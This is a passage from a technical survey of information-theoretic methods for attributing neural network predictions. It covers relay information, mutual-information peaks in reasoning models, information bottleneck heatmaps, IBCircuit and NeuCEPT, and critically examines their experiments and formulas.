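The flow predicted the damage moderately well in the early layers of the smallest networks, and poorly elsewhere. In the last layer, the two output neurons give the same information, so cutting a connection to one of them leaves the other intact. In the MNIST network, a single connection probably matters too little for its removal to show.

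Part of the correlation may come from the size of the weights, which is included in the flow on each connection. Removing a large weight changes the next neuron's input more, whatever information the connection transmits. Comparing the flow with weight size alone would show how much the information adds to the correlation.

In a second experiment, Venkatesh and colleagues used the two messages together, gradually reducing the weights of the neurons or connections with the most attribute flow relative to label flow. On the artificial data, this lowered bias by almost 10 percentage points on average and accuracy by only 2. Starting with those that had the most label flow relative to attribute flow lowered accuracy and raised bias. On the census data, choosing neurons or connections at random gave results between those of the two orders, which is better evidence that the measured flows are related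 to function. They also tried reducing whole paths, scoring each path by its weakest connection instead of by a product.

They answer yes to the question in their title, but describe two ways a neuron's flow can fail to match its effect. A neuron can have a large flow but no outgoing weights, or it can act as a gate. As an example of a gate, suppose that $M$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that a neuron $W$ is independently 0 or −2 with equal probability. A ReLU neuron that adds them outputs $M$ when $W$ is 0, and 0 otherwise, so its output carries 0.31 bits about $M$. $W$ has no flow about $M$ under any conditioning, yet fixing it at 0 raises the output's information about $M$ to 1 bit.

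### Relay information

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, measure what a group of neurons passes from input to output that the rest of its layer does not. If $T_R$ is the group's activations, $T_0$ the activations of the rest of the layer, $Y$ the true label and $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, the relay information is

$$I_R = I(Y;\hat{Y} \mid T_0) - I(Y;\hat{Y} \mid T_0, T_R)$$

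In a network with one hidden layer, the hidden activations together determine the predicted class, so the second term is zero, apart from binning errors. Relay information is then the information that the label and the prediction share, given the rest of the layer. If the network is always right, this equals the uncertainty about the label that remains once the rest of the layer is known. Each neuron in an exclusive-or pair therefore has 1 bit of relay information, and each of two identical neurons has none.

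A layer of 20 neurons has more than a million possible groups, so Hintze and Adami use a greedy search, which makes the best choice at each step without looking further ahead:

1. Start with all the neurons in the group.
2. Try moving each neuron out of the group in turn, and measure the relay information that remains.
3. Permanently move out the neuron whose loss costs the least.
4. Repeat until the group is empty, which gives a candidate group of every size.

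For 20 neurons, the search takes 210 calculations and about 30 seconds, compared with about 24 hours for testing every group. In an exhaustive check, fewer than 0.9% of groups had at least as much information as those the search found.

Hintze and Adami acknowledge that the search can fail when neurons repeat each other. In their account, removing one of two copies loses no information because the other remains, so the choice between them is arbitrary. This is true of the information that the remaining group carries, but under the conditional definition the removed copy counts among the neurons already known, so the relay information of the remaining copy falls to zero. The measure can therefore miss a group that the network uses if a duplicate exists elsewhere in the layer.

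They tested the method on two MNIST classifiers with 20 hidden neurons, after sorting each neuron's activations into two clusters. One was an ordinary network, and the other was a control assembled from ten small networks, each with two hidden neurons and trained to recognize a single digit, so they knew which neurons served which digit. In the control, the search correctly identified each pair. It also found a neuron that appeared to relay information about the digit 1 but was entirely redundant. In the ordinary network, the information was spread over many neurons, and removing a single relay neuron often had little effect because others carried the same information.

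Hintze and Adami then set groups of neurons to zero and measured how much worse the network recognized each digit. Larger groups tend to have more relay information, and removing them also does more damage, so Hintze and Adami included group size in a regression. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in damage in the control and at least 45% in the ordinary network, and it had a much stronger influence than group size. The groups overlap heavily, which exaggerates the very high statistical significance reported, but the effect is still substantial.

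Relay information matched the effects of removal more closely here than most single-neuron scores did, probably because it measures what the rest of the layer cannot supply, and ablating the group leaves the network with only the rest of the layer. The match is imperfect partly because the output weights stay fixed, so the remaining neurons may still hold information about the digit in a form that those weights cannot use.

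### Information peaks in reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so information about the answer can also change from one token to the next. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) track this information in QwQ-32B and in five models that learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. At each token, they take the last layer's hidden state, which is the vector of activations it outputs, and compare it with the hidden state the model produces when it reads the correct answer. The output variable is therefore the correct answer rather than the model's own answer.

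Mutual information between such large vectors is hard to estimate, so they use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) in its place:

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_X H K_Y H)$$

The matrix $K_X$ holds the similarity between each pair of $n$ hidden states, $K_Y$ holds the similarity between the corresponding answers, $H$ subtracts the averages, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. HSIC measures dependence, though not in bits, and is high if samples with similar hidden states also have similar answers.

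Qian and colleagues used 100 competition problems from the MATH data set and plotted a separate curve for each. It is unclear what the $n$ samples are for a single problem, since it provides one hidden state per token and one correct answer. True mutual information would be zero because the answer to a given problem does not vary. Each curve must therefore measure some kind of similarity between two vectors, which is hard to justify calling information about the answer.

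A token counts as a peak if its value exceeds the third quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the first and third quartiles, a common rule for outliers. Peaks made up between 0.5% and 4.8% of tokens, depending on the model. The lowest figure is barely above the roughly 0.35% that normally distributed noise would produce, while the highest is far above it. The models that these reasoning models were trained from had lower average values and weaker peaks.

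To find which words correspond to the peaks, Qian and colleagues passed the hidden states through the model's output layer and took the most probable token. Frequent results included "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Let", which they call thinking tokens. In some models, ordinary words such as "the", "to" and "and" were also common.

They support the importance of the peaks with a theorem that bounds the probability of a wrong answer:

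$$p_{\text{error}} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[H(Y) - \sum_j I(Y;h_j \mid h_1,\dots,h_{j-1})\Big]$$

Here $Y$ is the correct answer and $h_j$ is the hidden state at token $j$. The sum counts only the information each state adds to the earlier ones, whereas the peaks are measured for each state on its own, so a peak that repeats earlier information would not lower the bound. The proof also assumes that the answer is the best possible guess from the hidden states, but the model's own answer may not be.

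Qian and colleagues then set the probability of the thinking tokens to zero, so that the model could not write them. Accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems fell considerably, while banning an equal number of randomly chosen other tokens had little effect. Accuracy sometimes rose as they banned more thinking tokens. When they banned "Wait", for example, the model sometimes wrote "But wait" instead. The random control is weak because thinking tokens such as "So" and "Let" are common in mathematical writing, while the model would probably have rarely used a randomly chosen token anyway.

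### Whether suppressing a word tests the information

Qian and colleagues measured the information in a hidden state that the model computes before it chooses the next word, so banning a word changes the choice but leaves that state in place. In a standard language model, later tokens can draw on the states that earlier layers computed for previous tokens, but not on those of the last layer. The last layer's state can therefore affect the rest of the reasoning only through the next word. "Wait" is the same word whatever the correct answer is, so it can pass on almost none of the information about the answer that the state may hold. The loss of accuracy under the ban shows that the model benefits from writing such words, but it doesn't show that the information measured in the hidden state helps the model reason.

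Experiments that insert doubt support this reading. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, treat "Wait" as a surface sign that a model is putting its uncertainty into words. They cut off failed solutions by two Qwen3 base models at different points and inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" before letting the model continue. The models then reached the correct answer in about 15% of cases. Without the phrase, they also recovered some correct answers, but almost none when 90% of the failed solution was already in place. The phrase contains nothing about the problem, so it must help by prompting the model to check its work. The test covers only failed solutions, and such doubts are often misplaced. When reasoning models questioned a step with no visible error, the reasoning was wrong only 24%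 of the time.

Banning these words does not reliably reduce accuracy. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) banned "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and similar words. QwQ-32B's accuracy rose from 91.3% to 95.5% on the AMC 2023 competition and from 66.7% to 68.0% on AIME 2025, but fell from 73.3% to 71.3% on AIME 2024. Its reasoning was 16–31% shorter. Smaller Qwen3 models that had learned from a larger model's outputs lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025.

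That difference may partly explain the conflict with Qian and colleagues, most of whose models also learned by imitation. Wang and colleagues also used a different list of banned words, which left "So", "Let" and "Therefore" available. In any case, a ban's effect depends on how the model learned to reason and what it can write instead, so that effect is a poor measure of the information at the banned word.

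Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) ran a more direct test in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve 1,319 school mathematics problems, once with written reasoning and once with only a final answer. They then copied the hidden state of a single reasoning token into the last position of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

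| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct with only an answer | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Problems that at least one copied state solved | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Success rate for states from verbs | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| Success rate for states from numbers used in a calculation | 13.2% | 11.5% |
| Success rate for the first quarter of the reasoning | 33.6% | 36.0% |
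| Success rate for the last quarter | 22.0% | 23.2% |

The figures above 99% are less impressive than they look because each problem allows a separate attempt for every reasoning token at about half of the layers, so the success rates are more informative. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% of the attempts still succeeded, so the content of the states matters.

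But that content need not be the answer. If hidden states accumulated information about the answer as the reasoning progressed, states from the end should work best, but they work worst. States from verbs and names often led the model to write out its reasoning again, while states from mathematical tokens tended to produce a short, wrong answer. A successful state may therefore carry an instruction to reason step by step more than a solution to the problem. Copying in a state from a different problem would test this, since it could pass on the instruction but not the answer.

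## Adding noise to find the activations a prediction needs

Copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another shows how that state can affect the output. Adding noise allows a similar test of every activation in a layer at once. If a network still makes its prediction after noise has replaced most of a layer's activations, the activations left intact are enough to produce it. The method of Schulz and colleagues, introduced earlier, measures the information from each activation in bits and searches for the mixture of signal and noise that keeps the fewest bits while preserving the prediction.

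### From the objective to a price per activation

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 2000 as a way to compress a variable $X$ while keeping what it reveals about another variable $Y$. The compressed version $Z$ should maximize

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X)$$

The trade-off weight $\beta$ is the penalty for each bit that $Z$ keeps about $X$. When $\beta$ is zero, it is best to keep everything. Keeping nothing is best once $\beta$ reaches 1, because $Z$ depends on $Y$ only through $X$ and so cannot hold more bits about $Y$ than about $X$.

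Other researchers had used this objective to train networks. Schulz and colleagues apply it to a network that someone has already trained, and they leave its weights unchanged. They choose one layer and mix each activation $R_i$ with random noise $\varepsilon_i$:

$$Z_i = \lambda_i R_i + (1-\lambda_i)\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \sigma_i^2)$$

The activation passes unchanged when $\lambda_i = 1$ and is fully replaced by noise when $\lambda_i = 0$. The noise has the activation's mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ over a set of pictures, so later layers receive values of the usual size.

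For one picture with target class $y$, the method adjusts the weights $\lambda_i$ to minimize

$$-\ln p(y \mid Z) + \beta \sum_i c_i$$

The first term is the negative log of the probability the network assigns to the target class. It replaces mutual information with the class, which would be zero for a single image. In Schulz and colleagues' experiments, the target is the true label.

The cost $c_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two Gaussians. One describes $Z_i$ for this picture and has mean $\lambda_i R_i + (1-\lambda_i)\mu_i$ and standard deviation $(1-\lambda_i)\sigma_i$. The other describes pure noise, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Let $r$ be the standardized activation $(R_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i$, the number of standard deviations by which the activation exceeds its mean. The standard formula for two Gaussians then gives, in nats,

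$$c = -\ln(1-\lambda) + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 r^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

| Weight $\lambda$ | Cost of an average activation ($r=0$) | Cost of an unusual activation ($r=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.46 bits | 1.18 bits |
| 0.9 | 2.61 bits | 4.94 bits |
| 0.99 | 5.92 bits | 8.75 bits |

The measured information grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches 1, since an exact continuous value carries infinite information. Unusual activations contribute more than average ones because noise alone would rarely produce them.

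Fitting the weights to a picture takes four steps:

1. Estimate the mean and variance of every activation in the layer from a set of pictures.
2. Start with every $\lambda$ at 0.993, so the noise has almost no effect.
3. Run ten copies of the picture with different noise, adjust the weights by gradient descent, and repeat ten times.
4. At each position, add up the costs over all feature maps, then enlarge the result to the size of the picture.

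The result is a heatmap measured in bits. Schulz and colleagues also smooth the weights across neighbouring positions, because later layers skip some positions and the weights would otherwise form a grid pattern. In a faster version, a second network predicts the weights from the activations, so they don't have to be fitted for each new picture.

### What the cost bounds and what a zero proves

The Gaussian that stands in for the true distribution $P(Z)$, here called $Q(Z)$, treats all activations as independent. The exact mutual information between a layer and its noisy version is

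$$I(R;Z) = \mathbb{E}_R\big[D(P(Z \mid R)\,\|\,Q(Z))\big] - D(P(Z)\,\|\,Q(Z))$$

The last term can't be negative, so the average penalty is at least as large as the mutual information. Suppose an activation follows a Gaussian distribution and $\lambda$ is 0.5 for every picture. The average penalty is 0.64 bits, but the activation passes only 0.50 bits, because mixing halves the variance while $Q$ has the original variance. The penalty also doesn't account for redundancy. If a second neuron copies the first and receives its own noise, the penalty doubles to 1.28 bits, while the information rises only to 0.79 bits.

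The bound also holds only on average. In the same example, the bound gives 1.18 bits for a picture with $r = 2$, but that picture's exact term in the mutual information is 1.58 bits. The bits on a single heatmap are therefore an estimate rather than a strict limit.

The meaning of a zero score does not depend on this approximation. An activation's score is zero only if $\lambda$ is zero, meaning that noise has completely replaced the activation. If the network still gives the target class a high score, the prediction did not need that activation, given what the others still pass on. For example, if a heatmap of a locomotive highlights the tracks and shows zero bits for the engine, the network can reach the label without the engine. In practice, the scores only come close to zero.

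However, Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that a zero doesn't prove that the network ignores the activation when there is no noise. In the earlier example of two identical neurons, where the next layer predicts "cat" when at least one of them fires, the method may replace one with noise although both contribute in the intact network. In a picture with several dogs, it may discard some of them. By contrast, it can detect that both neurons of an exclusive-or pair matter, since noise in either one makes the prediction unreliable.

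An activation can also get a zero because it counts as evidence against the target class. The image classifier ResNet-50 labelled 76.0% of test pictures correctly without noise and 98.4% with weights fitted to each picture, because the fitting uses the correct label and can suppress whatever favours other classes. So for a picture that the network gets wrong, the heatmap may explain an answer that the unaltered network did not give. The second network, which predicts the weights without seeing the label, lowered accuracy to 66.0% at the same trade-off weight.

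### Tests on image classifiers

No one knows the correct heatmap for a trained network, so researchers use indirect tests. Schulz and colleagues compared their method with ten others on the image classifiers ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Their degradation test replaces small tiles of a picture with a constant colour, once from the highest-scored tile to the lowest and once in reverse. Each order gives a curve of the target class's probability, and the method's score is the area between the two curves. The bounding-box test draws a box around the object, counts the $n$ pixels in it, and measures what share of the $n$ highest-scored pixels fall inside.

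| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 | Bounding box, ResNet-50 | Bounding box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise fitted to each picture | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| Noise predicted by a second network | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.420 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| Random scores | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

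In the degradation test, Schulz and colleagues' method had a small lead over Guided Grad-CAM, the strongest of the other methods, which builds its map from gradients and the activations of the last convolutional layer. With larger tiles, Guided Grad-CAM did slightly better on ResNet-50. Schulz and colleagues also chose their method's settings by searching for a high degradation score, but ran the other methods with published settings. Their method's lead was much larger in the bounding-box test, but a box marks the object's location, and a network may rely on something outside it.

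A third test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. A heatmap that explains the network should then change. Once the final layer was random, the fitted-noise maps' similarity to the originals fell by about 0.4 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, an older gradient method, stayed similar to the originals even when a large share of the weights were random.

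### Bottlenecks on the input and in text models

A deep layer gives a blurry heatmap because it has few spatial positions. An early layer has more, but its activations fit the Gaussian approximation less well, so the method overestimates the information by more and adds too much noise. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a picture of a broom, which disappears from the heatmap as the bottleneck moves toward the first layer of VGG-16.

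Their own method, InputIBA, puts the noise on the pixels themselves:

1. Fit an ordinary bottleneck at a deep layer, where the Gaussian approximation is reasonable.
2. Train a generative model to find a noisy version of the picture that produces the same distribution of activations at that layer. This gives each pixel a first weight $g$.
3. Fit the final weights $\lambda$ on the pixels, using the noisy picture from the previous step in place of pure noise as the reference for the cost.

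The cost of a pixel becomes

$$\ln\frac{1-g\lambda}{1-\lambda} + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2(1-g)^2r^2}{2(1-g\lambda)^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

With $g = 0$ this is the original formula. For a pixel with $r = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, it gives 2.05 bits instead of 4.94 when $g = 0.8$, and 0 bits when $g = 1$. Keeping the pixels that the deep layer needs therefore adds few bits, but the formula no longer measures all the information that a pixel passes on.

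Zhang and colleagues measured how much of each map's total score fell inside the object's bounding box, using 1,000 images and a range of thresholds. InputIBA scored 0.476 and the original method scored 0.356. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.421, but its maps barely change when the network's weights are randomized. A map can therefore mark the object well without explaining the network. One InputIBA map took 24 seconds on a fast graphics card.

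A more convincing test removes the pixels with the highest scores and then retrains the network. Without retraining, a drop in accuracy might only reflect the network's unfamiliarity with damaged pictures. On CIFAR-10, removing pixels in the order given by either bottleneck method lowered accuracy, while removing up to 70% of them in the order given by Integrated Gradients did not. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations, which produce smoother maps, did slightly better than the bottleneck methods, and smoothing InputIBA's maps eliminated the difference.

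*Learning to Explain*, by Chen and colleagues, also works on the input, selecting a fixed number of words or pixels. It adds no noise and passes on each selected feature in full, so it doesn't need to estimate information in bits.

Text poses a different problem, because a position in a hidden layer may not correspond to a single word. Zhang and colleagues trained a recurrent network to judge film reviews. This kind of network reads one word at a time and carries its state forward. In their example, a bottleneck in a hidden layer marked every word as important, while InputIBA picked out relevant words.

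Transformers also mix information between positions, but Jiang, Tang and colleagues (*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, 2020) got useful results from a hidden layer of the language model BERT. They inserted the bottleneck after the ninth of its 12 layers, removed the 11% of tokens with the highest scores, and measured how much the probability of the target class fell.

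| Method | Film reviews (IMDB) | Inference between sentences (MNLI) | News topics (AG News) | Inference between sentences (RTE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise bottleneck | 0.229 | 0.374 | 0.029 | 0.059 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.226 | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| LIME | 0.038 | 0.244 | 0.033 | 0.014 |
| Random tokens | 0.011 | 0.106 | 0.008 | 0.012 |

LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. The bottleneck found more influential tokens than either of the other two methods on three of these data sets but not on AG News, where no method lowered the probability by more than 4 percentage points.

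### The choice of layer and trade-off weight

The most common objection to noise-based attribution is that its result depends on which layer receives the noise and on the value of $\beta$, and the theory settles neither. Jiang and colleagues got their best results on film reviews from layers 1, 8 and 9 of BERT, and found that a very small $\beta$ made the bottleneck no more useful than the activations themselves. On ResNet-50, Schulz and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ to ten times their preferred value reduced accuracy from 98.4% to 42.7%, and that a hundred times the preferred value removed all the information and left a uniform map.

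Choosing the layer by eye can make the explanations look better than they are. Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa (2025), in *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences*, explained two detectors of faked videos. For each, they compared maps from several layers and kept the layer with the clearest maps. They then asked eight people to mark the most suspicious regions in 27 faked videos. The region that most people chose appeared in the explanation for 63% of the videos with one detector and 41% with the other. This agreement is hard to interpret because they had already chosen layers whose maps made sense to people.

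*Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines how the choice of layer changes the map in vision transformers, which process a picture as a grid of patches. For the same prediction, one layer's map might highlight a barrel while another layer's map highlights the wheels beside it. No single layer gave the best map for most pictures.

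The CoIBA method adds noise in a whole range of layers, such as layers 4 to 12, and gives each patch a single weight $\lambda$ for all of them. A patch with zero weight becomes noise in all these layers. If the model still makes the same prediction, this is stronger evidence that the prediction doesn't need the patch than a zero at one layer would be, because no later layer in the range can restore the patch's signal. In tests on 6,000 pictures, removing the highest-scored pixels first reduced the target class's probability faster with CoIBA's maps than with single-layer maps. The probability averaged 13.0% over the whole removal with CoIBA's maps, compared with 17.2% with single-layer maps.

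CoIBA penalizes only the information that passes the first bottleneck. The justification is that this limits the average over all the bottlenecks, but the data processing inequality, on which it relies, doesn't guarantee that limit. Suppose the first bottleneck passes one Gaussian activation with $\lambda = 0.5$, and the next layer copies the result into ten activations with independent noise. The first bottleneck passes 0.50 bits, and the second passes 1.29 bits about its own input. The total penalty may therefore be too low, although this doesn't change what a zero means.

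CoIBA still requires choosing a first layer, a last layer and a trade-off weight. The supplement to *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* lists searches over all three.

### Image-text models and a method without noise

Models such as CLIP turn a picture and a caption into vectors and compare them using the cosine of the angle between them. These models have no fixed list of classes, so an explanation needs a different output variable. M2IB, the method in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023), also adds noise, but preserves the match between the picture and the caption. It can explain either one, and it works with any model that maps different kinds of data into a shared vector space.

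Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, object that random noise makes M2IB's maps vary between runs, that $\beta$ can change them completely, and that a cost in bits is never negative, so it can't mark features that reduce the match. Their alternative multiplies all the activations $z$ of a layer by the same number $\lambda$ and lets the variance of the noise shrink to zero. As $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0, the bottleneck closes. The score of position $i$ is its share of the resulting change in similarity $S$, added up over the channels $c$:

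$$A_i = \sum_c z_{ic} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\lambda z)}{\partial z_{ic}}\, d\lambda$$

The scores can be negative, need no $\beta$ and are the same on every run. But they no longer measure information, because in Zhu and colleagues' formula, the information that the bottleneck passes grows without limit as the noise disappears. The calculation is now that of Integrated Gradients, applied to hidden activations with zero as the starting point.

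The method did well in the paper's tests, which measure how much the model's confidence drops when it is given only the highest-scored parts of a picture or caption. A smaller drop is better.

| Data set | Picture, M2IB | Picture, without noise | Caption, M2IB | Caption, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet | 1.16 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 0.42 |
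| Flickr8k | 1.47 | 1.45 | 2.08 | 0.46 |

The choice of layer still mattered. On ImageNet, the drop for captions was 0.42 at layer 9 and more than 2.3 at layers 3 and 6, while layer 3 was best for pictures. Computing the integral in 20 steps instead of 5 more than doubled the drop for captions on two of the three data sets, although more steps should in theory make the scores more accurate. The good results for captions may therefore depend partly on a rough approximation.

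### IBCircuit: noise on a language model's components

A heatmap locates evidence in the input. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the same objective to find a circuit, a small set of a language model's components that can perform a task without the rest. The components are either attention heads or the connections between parts of the model.

Each component has one weight $\lambda$ for all the prompts in a task, so the result explains a kind of prediction rather than a single prediction. The output variable is the model's own next-token distribution. The loss combines the divergence between the original model's distribution and the noisy model's with a penalty on the information each component passes on. After training, Bian and colleagues keep the components with the largest weights.

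They tested IBCircuit mainly on GPT-2, using two tasks that earlier researchers had studied in detail:

- In indirect object identification, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other.
- In Greater-Than, the model reads that a war lasted from 1741 to "17" and should complete a later year. The score is the total probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones.

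The rival methods for attention heads were ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and checks the effect; attribution patching, which estimates those effects from gradients; and subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the components. To score a circuit, Bian and colleagues replaced all activations outside it with those from altered prompts, such as ones with different names.

On the names task, IBCircuit recovered the heads in the previously published circuit better than the other methods did. Its small circuits also scored higher than theirs, but its circuits scored lower above 90 heads, where the difference in logits was still about 4. On Greater-Than, ACDC recovered the published circuit better than IBCircuit did and produced better small circuits, but the two methods were about equal above 70 heads. Bian and colleagues suggest that Greater-Than is harder for their method because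 it has many correct answers.

IBCircuit did better with connections, beating ACDC and the gradient method on both tasks. On Greater-Than, it kept a score above 50% and a divergence below 0.15 even with very few connections. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, its circuits with 30,000 to 70,000 of the 2.2 million connections gave a larger difference in logits than the gradient method's.

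These results are weaker evidence for the role of information than the method's name suggests. When Bian and colleagues trained the weights without the information cost, the method recovered the names circuit only slightly less well, but it did far worse without the term that preserves the output. Most of the success therefore seems to come from measuring how strongly the output changes when noise is added to a component, which is a gradual form of ablation.

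Bian and colleagues' formula for the total information penalty also cannot work as printed. They derive the same penalty per component as Schulz and colleagues, but their total replaces a sum of logarithms with the logarithm of a negative sum, and a negative number has no real logarithm.

### Unfamiliar activations

A network may react to noise for reasons other than lost information. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, lists inputs unlike the real data as a common cause of misleading explanations. The same concern applies to hidden activations.

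Schulz and colleagues reduce the problem by matching the mean and variance of the noise to those of each activation, which disturbs later layers less than setting activations to zero would. Bian and colleagues make a similar argument for noise over fixed replacement values. But the noise is still drawn independently for each activation, even though neighbouring activations in a real picture tend to vary together. In ResNet-50, the chosen layer comes just after a ReLU, so its real activations are never negative, but Gaussian noise often is. Partial mixing also shrinks the variance, as in the example where $\lambda = 0.5$ halves it.

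This makes high scores less reliable than low ones. An activation may keep a high weight because the prediction depends on its information, or because noise there disrupts later layers. A low score means the prediction held despite the unnatural noise. Even low scores are not completely reliable, because the fitted weights might themselves push the network toward the target class. With a trade-off weight one tenth of the preferred value, ResNet-50 labelled every test picture correctly, including the 24% it normally gets wrong. Fitting the weights to a class clearly absent from the picture would show how far they can push the network.

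### Location without mechanism

A heatmap can show that a prediction depends on a dog's ears and snout, but not what the network computes from them. The method loses some detail when it adds up the information measured in all feature maps at each position. Separate values would show which feature maps passed the signal, but CoIBA cannot provide them because it gives all the channels of a patch the same weight. IBCircuit identifies heads and connections, which is closer to a mechanism, but it does not explain what each head does.

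Sarpong and Commey draw a related distinction between attribution, which divides a prediction among features, and a causal effect, which is the change in the prediction after an intervention on one feature. Noise-based methods intervene on all activations together, so the score of one activation depends on how much noise the others received. The score does not predict the effect of removing that activation alone.

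## Critical neurons defined as the smallest informative set

NeuCEPT, the method of Vu and colleagues, takes inputs of one predicted class and looks in each layer for the smallest set of neurons that together hold the information about the class's logit. It then groups the inputs by the activations of these neurons, assuming that each group shows a different way of reaching the prediction. The search uses only observed activations, unlike methods that find critical paths by pruning the network. Noise-based methods score every activation for a single picture, so a researcher still has to decide how high a score makes a neuron important.

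### The layer-by-layer objective

Let $Z_l$ be the activations of layer $l$, let $Z_l^S$ be the activations of a set $S$ of neurons in that layer, and let $Y$ be the logit, which the network computes in layer $L$. Vu and colleagues start at the last hidden layer and look for the set with the most information about the logit:

$$S_{L-1} = \arg\max_{S}\, I(Z_{L-1}^{S};Y)$$

They then work backward. In every earlier layer, the critical neurons are the ones with the most information about the critical neurons of the next layer:

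$$S_l = \arg\max_{S}\, I\big(Z_l^{S};\,Z_{l+1}^{S_{l+1}}\big)$$

Both searches limit complexity, for example by setting a maximum number of neurons. Without a limit, the whole layer would always be an optimal answer, because adding a neuron to a set never reduces the set's information.

The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as layers get wider. A layer of 100 neurons has about 17 trillion possible sets of ten. Building up a set one neuron at a time is much faster but can fail. Each neuron of an exclusive-or pair carries no information alone, so a search that always adds the most informative neuron may miss both. The maximum is also poorly defined, since any set that determines the logit exactly has infinite information about it.

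### From a maximum to a Markov blanket

Vu and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with a condition that a set either meets or does not. The Markov blanket of the logit at layer $l$, written $M_l(Y)$, is the smallest set of neurons in that layer that makes the logit independent of all the others:

$$I\big(Y;\,Z_l^{\text{others}} \mid Z_l^{M_l(Y)}\big) = 0$$

The Markov blanket contains all the information the layer has about the logit, so no other set of neurons in the layer can be more informative. The condition also avoids the infinite values, because it only requires that the remaining neurons add no information. But it no longer limits the size of the set, so the blanket may be large.

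Working backward still means finding the blanket of a whole set of neurons at every step, which requires the joint distribution of many activations. Vu and colleagues avoid this with a theorem. If $S_l$ is the set that the backward search finds at layer $l$, then

$$M_l(Y) \subseteq S_l$$

Any neuron in the blanket of the logit itself is therefore also in the set that the full search would have found. For a network with two hidden layers, the argument runs as follows:

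1. The logit's blanket in the second layer holds everything that layer reveals about the logit.
2. The set $S$ in the first layer holds everything that the first layer reveals about that blanket.
3. Given $S$, the other neurons of the first layer therefore add nothing about the logit.
4. If only one smallest set has this property, $S$ must contain it.

The two sets can differ. The earlier network computes $2A+B$ and $A$ from binary features $A$ and $B$, then subtracts twice the second value from the first to output $B$. The neuron $2A+B$ has a different value for each combination of features, so it is the output's blanket by itself. Working backward from that neuron selects both features, while solving for the output directly selects only $B$.

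Solving for the output directly gives the better answer about the features, because the output does not depend on $A$. But in the hidden layer, the blanket omits the neuron that copies $A$, and setting that neuron to zero changes the output whenever $A$ is 1. The blanket contains the neurons an ideal observer would need to read to know the output, but the network computes the output with fixed weights and may depend on other neurons too.

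The theorem lets NeuCEPT analyze every layer separately and in parallel, always with the logit as the output variable. The drawback is that the critical neurons of one layer are no longer directly connected to those of the next, so NeuCEPT produces a list for each layer rather than a path through the network.

### Knockoffs and the false discovery rate

Even a single blanket is hard to find exactly, so Vu and colleagues estimate it with Model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that selects the variables that matter to an outcome from a very large number of candidates. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Panning for Gold*. In a study of Crohn's disease with 377,749 genetic variants and 4,913 people, it yielded twice as many discoveries as the original analysis of the same data.

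Its guarantee concerns the false discovery rate, the expected share of false selections among everything selected:

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{number of false selections}}{\text{number of selections}}\right]$$

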